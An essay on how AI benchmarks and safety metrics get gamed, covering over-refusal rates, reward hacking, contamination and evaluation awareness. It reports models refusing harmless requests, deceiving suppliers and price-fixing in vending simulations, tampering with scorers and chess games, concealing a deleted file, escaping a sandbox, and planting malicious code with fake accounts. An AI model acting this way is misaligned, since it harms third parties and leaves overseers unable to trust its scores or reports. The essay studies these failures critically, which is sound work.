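The simplest case is a quiz that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores higher on average even when the question is a stranger's birthday and the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that this is why models keep making up plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

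The accompanying article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it is wrong nearly three times as often. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse their order, with gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring 20.7 and o4-mini 20.3. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a grader that sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so the benchmark does record errors, but they are left out when somebody reports only the correct answers.

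Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, such as 90%, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is 80% confident scores better on average by answering "I don't know".

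The scoring only partly explains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text, because facts like birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the resulting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The scoring is meant to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. The two models in the table also differ in other ways, so the comparison shows which behaviour accuracy scoring rewards but doesn't prove that the scoring made o4-mini guess.

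Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests have the opposite problem. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which a model may refuse because it contains the same alarming word. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 models with downloadable weights. These are some of their results on one benchmark:

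| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Anyone who chose by the last column alone would pick Falcon over Qwen. Falcon gives about one fewer unsafe answer per 600 harmful requests, but it refuses nearly one harmless request in ten. A high overall refusal rate is not a reliable sign of safety either, since Airavata refuses many requests and still gives many unsafe answers. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03).

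That near-zero correlation is also evidence against the idea that safety always reduces helpfulness, and Qwen did well on both. But the trade-off does appear when a developer trains one model harder to refuse, which comparisons between different models don't show. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that a training method called R2D achieved a high refusal rate on harmful requests, often by refusing many more harmless ones too. However, Kim and Kim found that training a model only on the reasons for refusing, without the stock phrases of refusal, reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level.

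The vending business is closest to Emergence World because it also runs for a long time and involves other agents. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, but its score is only its final bank balance, as TechFeed explains. The score doesn't measure honesty, which can conflict with profit.

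In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to BusinessDay. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 made some of this money by falsely telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, which got it a 40% price cut, and by avoiding paying refunds. In its review of the year, it listed the avoided refunds among its successes, with savings of "hundreds of dollars". Futurism reported that in a competitive version of the test, where several models run machines at the same location, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

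Later models have varied in how much they deceive. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a May 2026 post whose full title adds "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had stopped lying about refunds and kept only some price-fixing. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to deceptive tactics. Claude Fable 5 invented a rival's lower quote to pressure a supplier, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average of $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

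The more honest Opus 4.8 earned less in this test, but that doesn't show that honesty lowers profit. Opus 4.8 also had trouble dealing with hostile agents, according to a post that Backlist relays, and at its highest setting it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. Either could have lowered its profit. As a counterexample, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive version using "clean tactics", according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), though the article's source is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

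So a model doesn't have to lie to do well at Vending-Bench, but the score doesn't penalise lying. BusinessDay says that Opus 4.6 was also told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, which a model might read as permission to cheat. Anchor's instructions to manufacture conflict present the same difficulty. Still, a company that picked its purchasing agent by this score would also get whatever habits came with the profit, including any lying.

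### Isn't low crime at least necessary?

A defender of the crime count could accept all of this and still argue that selecting for low crime does no harm, because a well-behaved model wouldn't commit hundreds of crimes. On this view, low crime is necessary for good behaviour, even if it isn't enough.

Suppose that 10 of 100 versions of a model are well behaved, and all 10 have low crime counts. Another 30 also have low counts, because their agents are idle, clumsy or dishonest in ways the count leaves out. If a developer picks at random from the 40 versions with low counts, the chance of getting a well-behaved one is 25%, compared with 10% if the developer picks from all 100.

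Now suppose the developer trains all 100 versions to lower their counts, and 80 of the 90 bad versions learn some way to do this without behaving any better. All ten good versions still pass, but so do 80 bad ones, so the chance of picking a good version from those that pass falls to 11%. A good version must still have a low count, but a low count is now only weak evidence that a version is good.

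The problem is worse if the developer insists on the lowest count rather than accepting any low one. Suppose the well-behaved versions are active and average one crime per run, perhaps because an agent like Kade occasionally hits back, while the idle versions commit none. The developer would then usually pick an idle version and reject the good ones. The objection is right that a good model will have a low count, but the model with the lowest count may not be the best, or even any good.

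### A limit or a target

The defender's point supports using the crime count as a limit rather than as a quantity to minimise. Speed limits work this way. We want drivers to stay under 30 miles an hour in a town, but we don't rank them by how slowly they go, because a parked car would rank first.

In the example with 100 dealings a day, a developer who minimises crime picks the idle town. A developer who accepts any town with at most one crime a day, and then picks the one that produces the most value, gets the ten-times-safer town. Both developers use the same count, but when it is used as a limit, agents gain nothing by doing less once they are below it.

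Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer can get people to spend time on a task by rewarding it or by restricting what else they can do, and that restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to measure. They expect a firm to let a salesperson on commission do more personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. Good conduct by an AI agent is hard to measure, which is a reason to forbid theft outright instead of rewarding the agent for stealing less.

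As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider requiring the robot to keep every feature missing from its instructions at its starting level. It could then no longer sacrifice those features, so any rise in its score would be a real improvement. They admit that this is hard, because it requires protecting features that nobody has listed. Their other suggestion is that people check on the robot regularly and change its instructions as the balance shifts, which in the website example would mean stepping in around the midway point.

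The difference also matters when giving an agent instructions. A resident told not to commit crimes only has to control its own behaviour, but one told to minimise the number of crimes in town has a reason to get suspicious neighbours voted out, which would kill them without adding to the count.

A limit has its own weaknesses. Somebody has to decide where to set it, and developers whose models are just above it will be tempted to do only what it takes to pass. Developers also still need a way to choose among the models that stay within the limit. Any measure they use, whether value produced, customer ratings or a scorecard of several indicators, will be another proxy that leaves something out.

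## Developers who choose, train on and publish their own measures

Doing only what it takes to get under a limit is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining variant, *adversarial* Goodhart. In this variant, one party uses a measure to make a decision, and another party that knows the measure and wants a good score for its own reasons acts to raise the score without serving the goal.

Ordinary incentives are enough to produce the "adversarial" form of Goodhart's law, even without malice. The daughter who picked thinner books wasn't trying to cheat her parents; they had offered a pound a book, and they got more books. An AI company's staff may test several versions of a model before launch, train on all the public code they can find, recommend the benchmark they trust most and help journalists write about the results. These practices are all defensible, but any of them can move a score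 away from what it is supposed to measure.

### Choosing among results

Chatbot Arena, run by the company LMArena, is a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. Developers could also enter unreleased models under code names and use the ratings to decide which version to release.

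Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing its Llama 4 models, partly by asking unnamed models who had made them. If all 27 versions were equally good, the best rating among them would be too high by about two standard deviations of noise, as with the 20 equal versions earlier. Meta's versions presumably did differ in quality, so part of the best version's higher rating would have reflected a real difference.

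To see how much luck affected the ratings, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model in the Arena. One got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. A 17-point gap means that the higher-rated model should win only about 52% of the time, but a company that entered one model twice and published the better rating would have gained four places.

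They also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. These shares matter because the data show what voters ask and like. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data brought no comparable gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

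LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that any developer could submit models for testing, so one that submitted more wasn't being treated better. It also said that publishing ratings for models the public couldn't use made no sense. Armand Joulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the figures for Google and said it had sent only one version of its Gemma 3 model for testing. Several of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

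LMArena's reply addresses the charge of unfairness better than the charge of inflated ratings. If every company tested 27 versions and published the one with the highest rating, the contest would be fair, but all the published ratings would be too high. Votes cast after a model's release can correct this because they measure the model again with new random error, as long as the site doesn't mix them with the votes used to choose the model.

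In the best-known case, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with an Arena rating that put it second. That rating was for an experimental version tuned for conversation, as the announcement mentioned. The version people could download came 32nd when it entered the ranking. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. Meta said it experimented with all kinds of custom variants, and its head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets.

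Emergence AI also chose which results to publish, releasing one of several runs for each town, but it disclosed this and had no model of its own in the comparison.

### Training on the test

Developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet, where researchers also publish benchmarks. If a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. Researchers call this *contamination*. It resembles the Texarkana contractors' teaching of test items, but is often unintentional.

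The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write a new test as much like the old one as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write about a thousand new problems of matching style and difficulty and kept them private. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new set. Models that were better at predicting the text of the old problems tended to show larger drops, as would be expected if they had seen those problems before. But many of the strongest models showed little or no drop, so scores can still carry some information after a benchmark has leaked.

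A more famous case is SWE-bench Verified, for years the most quoted test of AI programming. Its 500 tasks come from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem and writes a fix, which the benchmark then tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after professional programmers had screened the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too.

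OpenAI gave two reasons. First, it had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found that at least 82 of them, about 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that could reject a correct fix. A model that solved every fair task and no others would therefore score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2 and leading models from Anthropic and Google, and found that each could reproduce the original human fix or exact task details for at least some problems. In one task, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained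 on.

These two faults make each other worse. Memorised answers help most on faulty tests that no honest solver can pass, so once models have solved the fair tasks, their scores can rise only through contamination. The result is a case of extremal Goodhart. Although a rise from 30% to 60% almost certainly meant better programming, a rise from 84% to 90% might mean better recall of the answers.

MMLU has a similar ceiling. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be evidence of cheating.

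OpenAI also had an interest here, since a company that drops one benchmark and recommends another influences which models look best. But it had helped create the benchmark it was criticising, and its own model was among those that had memorised the answers.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

For programming, a developer can write new problems and see whether the score holds. The same check works for alignment. A developer who trains a model to behave well in one test of misbehaviour can see how it behaves in a situation the training didn't include.

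*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to its task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and part of the fall may have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

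*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. The researchers gave it standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. It then behaved well in tests that also resembled chats, but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. A developer who published only the chat results would have reported that the problem was fixed.

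Together, the two studies suggest that training on a published test of misbehaviour is more likely to improve behaviour outside the test if the training covers many kinds of situation, although neither study trained a model on such a test and then measured its behaviour elsewhere. The first study's principles and evaluations both covered many situations. In the second, the safety training covered one kind of situation, and the improvement was largely limited to it.

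Training a model inside Emergence World would be more like the second case, because it would cover only three labelled tools in one town. After training a model on the town, a developer could test it in an office simulation to see whether the effect carried over. If thefts fell in the town and misuse of customer data also fell in the office, the training would have changed more than the model's use of those three tools.

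No developer is known to have trained a model on the Emergence World crime count. Doing so would be practical, though, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues have rebuilt the town.

### Choosing the yardstick

Late in 2026 the two leading American AI companies argued in public about which measure should limit them. Both wanted the industry to slow down at certain points until it could monitor its models better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric.

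Developers build a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Its *loss* on a piece of text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, since loss is its logarithm.

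*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures, which are easier to understand as probabilities. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.99 predicts as well as one that gives every correct token a probability of 37%.

| Model or stage | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
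| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

The measure has advantages. OpenAI has tracked it privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This makes contamination much less likely than with a public benchmark. Models have also not yet reached a ceiling on the scale. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

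Perplexity may also be a better basis for limits than computing power, which earlier proposals often used, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. A limit based on those outside estimates would not have covered these models.

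Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive for the proposal. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

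Nearly all the arguments for perplexity, however, come from its use as a research tool, where a company wants the loss to be low and has no reason to fool itself. Under a limit on how well a model may predict, the company instead wants its model to look worse at prediction than it is, which is much easier than making it look better.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a company building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Any auditor would notice that, but a smaller version could work. Suppose one token in every hundred is of some unimportant kind, and a company trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to give those tokens a probability of one in a million. Each would contribute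 13.8 to the average instead of about 0.76. The loss would rise to 0.89, close to GPT-4's, while the model remained just as good at mathematics.

Larsen and colleagues think technical auditors could catch such tricks by reading the training code and data and briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities it had learned to hide. They worry more about cases where nobody can say whether a change counts as gaming. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or change how it divides text into tokens. Either change could have a good technical reason and also raise the measured loss.

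Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them: loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number by how they arrange training or format the test, and a cap could push development towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

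The first drawback has the clearest evidence. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and improves a model's answers without improving its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
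| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses. Loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Kaplan, quoted by Faisal), and a safety limit requires an upper bound.

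The capability scores are also a proxy, and Anthropic calculated them. But only large errors in the scores would undermine the argument, because GPT-4o and o3 perform very differently on almost any test.

The third drawback, the shift towards reinforcement learning, is a plausible prediction about what companies would do. A company that had reached the cap could keep its promise and still put all its resources into the next stage of training. That stage puts models under the kind of optimisation pressure that made quality fall in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore lead companies to rely more on the kind of training in which it is harder to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour.

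Under a cap, companies could also put effort into discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the cap were lifted, one company broke it, or somebody stole the methods, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the cap. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would limit research on such methods as well as their use.

In OpenAI's defence, Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", not on perplexity alone. He had also named four problems, which Larsen and colleagues list: the difficulty of comparing companies, the gap between the number and any practical test of danger, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low the loss can go. Much of Kaplan's case therefore expands on a weakness OpenAI had already admitted.

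Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour the proposal. They argue that an incomplete limit would slow one kind of progress, and that the industry could amend it once somebody gamed it. They think others could fairly easily build a shared dataset to deal with the comparison problem. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

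That omission is probably the weakest part of the plan. Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in how it divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also relays Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Outsiders can't settle either question without access to the test.

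Kaplan would combine several measures instead: a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also plans to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to report a flattering number.

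Several measures together are harder to game than one, but each of these has a weakness. A capability score made of benchmarks can rise because test questions appear in the training data. If the score were subject to a limit, a company would want it to be low and could put less effort into the tests. How much AI speeds up research is hard to define, even for a company that wants an honest answer. Kaplan has the stronger argument about using loss as the only limit. The two companies disagree less than the headlines implied about whether a loss limit would help alongside others.

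### From "not a benchmark" to "the safest"

Emergence World is a *showcase experiment*, a demonstration published to show AI behaviour to a wide audience and usually summed up in one striking number. The blog post by Akkil and colleagues has a section headed "Why a Simulation Platform, Not a Benchmark" and presents the comparison of the five towns as an illustration of what the platform can do.

But the same post encourages readers to rank the models. It names each town after its model, plots the crime totals on one graph, and says that Claude Sonnet 4.6 "demonstrated the strongest social stability". The disclaimer about causal claims comes much later, after five findings with names such as "The Creativity-Stability Tension". That finding suggests that agents optimised for creativity may be "structurally predisposed" to instability. The suggestion is based on the Gemini town, which had both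 the richest output and the most violence, but one town is very little evidence for a claim about how agents are built.

*Fortune*'s headline changed "strongest social stability" to "safest". In the article, Angelo more carefully called Claude's town "the most socially stable", but he didn't mention that the figures came from one run per town or that the company had disclaimed causal conclusions. The headline's wording matters because "safest" sounds like a property of a product that a reader might buy, rather than a description of what happened in a town.

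Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* put Grok's "crime spree" in its headline. It was more sceptical than most coverage, noting that the company hadn't defined a crime and that the towns had lasted for different lengths of time. But it reported that the Claude town had passed 98% of its 58 proposals. In the blog post, 98% is the share of individual votes in favour, which can differ from the share of proposals passed. For example, if nine out of ten voters back every proposal, all the proposals pass.

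The researchers chose a graph that showed a dramatic difference, a headline writer chose a short word for it, and readers saw the short word. Nobody needed to mislead anyone, but each step dropped a qualification and made the count more valuable to whoever had the lowest one. The study gave any company that wants a similar headline a new reason to care about its crime total, even though the researchers never offered the count as a target.

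Emergence AI stands to gain from the remedy it recommends. Akkil and colleagues conclude that "formally verified safety architectures must become a foundational layer of future autonomous AI systems". Formal verification means proving mathematically that software can't break a stated rule, rather than testing it and finding no violation. Gizmodo pointed out that "Emergence happens to offer just such a thing". Angelo closed with the recommendation and didn't mention the company's interest in it.

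The recommendation could still be right despite the company's commercial interest. A proof that software always blocks the arson command would be better than a few tests. But the five towns didn't compare a verified system with an unverified one, so they don't show how much such a system would help. The blog post also makes a stronger claim, that there "appears to be no reliable way" to bound agents' behaviour through neural networks alone. The towns offer limited support for this, because the Claude town had no such block and no crimes. One town without crimes doesn't prove that training is reliable, but the company sells an alternative to training, so it had little reason to emphasise that result.

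## Models that recognise a test or exploit its scoring

Developers and journalists can distort a score without the model's involvement. A capable model can also respond to the measure itself, because it reads the task, can often infer how its output will be scored, and may detect signs that the task is a test.

Suppose the daughter's parents start giving her a short quiz after each book. If she copies the answers printed at the back, she gets full marks without reading the book. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the scorer did not intend. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

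Now suppose she reads carefully when her mother is in the room and skims when she is alone. She hasn't cheated, but her mother gets the wrong idea of how she reads. Similarly, a model with *evaluation awareness* recognises that somebody is probably testing it, and may then behave differently from how it does in ordinary use.

Reward hacking and evaluation awareness can each happen without the other. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work passes is reward hacking even if it identifies the task as real work for a customer, and a model can recognise an evaluation and still do the task honestly. Reward hacking makes the score wrong about the evaluation itself, since the model didn't do what it was credited with. With evaluation awareness, the score may accurately reflect what the model did in the evaluation but misrepresent its behaviour elsewhere.

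### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of behaviour that counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

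| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top of the table is uncertain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly covers the range from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 4 Neon. But uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

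A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model is safe in general. Gray Swan also tests whether agents resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test.

A measured cheating rate also depends on how much cheating the testers detect. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

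How clearly the designer states the rules also matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess against the best chess programs. In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine and did not mention it in its final answer. It won 19 games and drew one. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and the model used the engine in none of five attempts.

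Five games is a small sample, since a model that still used the engine 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of never using it. Even so, the fall from 20 out of 20 suggests that the model had been reading "ability" to include its tools, an understandable reading for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. Its silence about using the engine is harder to excuse. But a page defining "your own ability" also reveals what the tester is looking for, so the model may have changed its behaviour because it recognised the test.

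### Telling cheating from inability

If a model can cheat, a pass no longer shows that it could do the task. One solution is to set a task that the model can't do. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research organisation Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs.

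No model could win honestly in this experiment, so every win came from cheating. The design therefore measures willingness to cheat cleanly, but only when a model has no honest way to win, and o3 might play fairly against an opponent it could beat.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, separated the two on tasks that models could sometimes solve. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, which makes 1,518 runs, and had every run audited individually. With the ordinary instructions, the results were:

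| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Passed without cheating | 26.1% |
| Passed by cheating | 15.4% |
| Did not pass | 58.5% |

An ordinary benchmark would have reported a pass rate of 41.5%. More than a third of those passes involved cheating, and for some models the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. Earlier audits of similar tests had found much less cheating. The American standards agency NIST, for example, had found it in only 0.3% of the logs from one popular cybersecurity benchmark.

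Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from one kind to another, much as agents in the rebuilt Emergence World switched crimes when they used up an allowance. A developer who checked only for the most common kind of cheating would have overestimated the improvement.

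Reward hacking can also do damage outside the test. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

### How researchers measure suspicion

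Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model remarks there, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Researchers can also ask the model whether it is in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used both methods, because a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

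The two methods can give very different results. When the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in simulated security exercises, the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% excludes any suspicion the model didn't write down, and the question itself may have prompted some of the 45%.

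In other tests, which included Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI found that every model could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. A model that can do this when asked may or may not do it while working.

A model's remarks about grading are a related sign. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, has a category called "verbalized metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade or reward it. Such reasoning can lead the model to exploit the grader or to behave well to impress the grader. The card also cautions readers to consider an absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

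Researchers test whether suspicion changes a model's actions, which these counts don't measure, by editing the record of a run. They change the information the model was given so that the setting looks more or less real, then let the model continue from that point. If its actions change, the edited evidence mattered. This is the most informative of the methods, but it depends on the model treating the edited record as genuine.

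### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

Mythos 5 was one of the agents that exceeded their instructions in the July 2026 tests mentioned earlier. UK AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

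In October the institute published a much larger set of replays. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each began partway through a security exercise, after several failed attempts, and included an outside party the model could attack to get further. Another AI model simulated the internet, so no attack could reach anyone. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to the outside party. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

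| Model | Attacked | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
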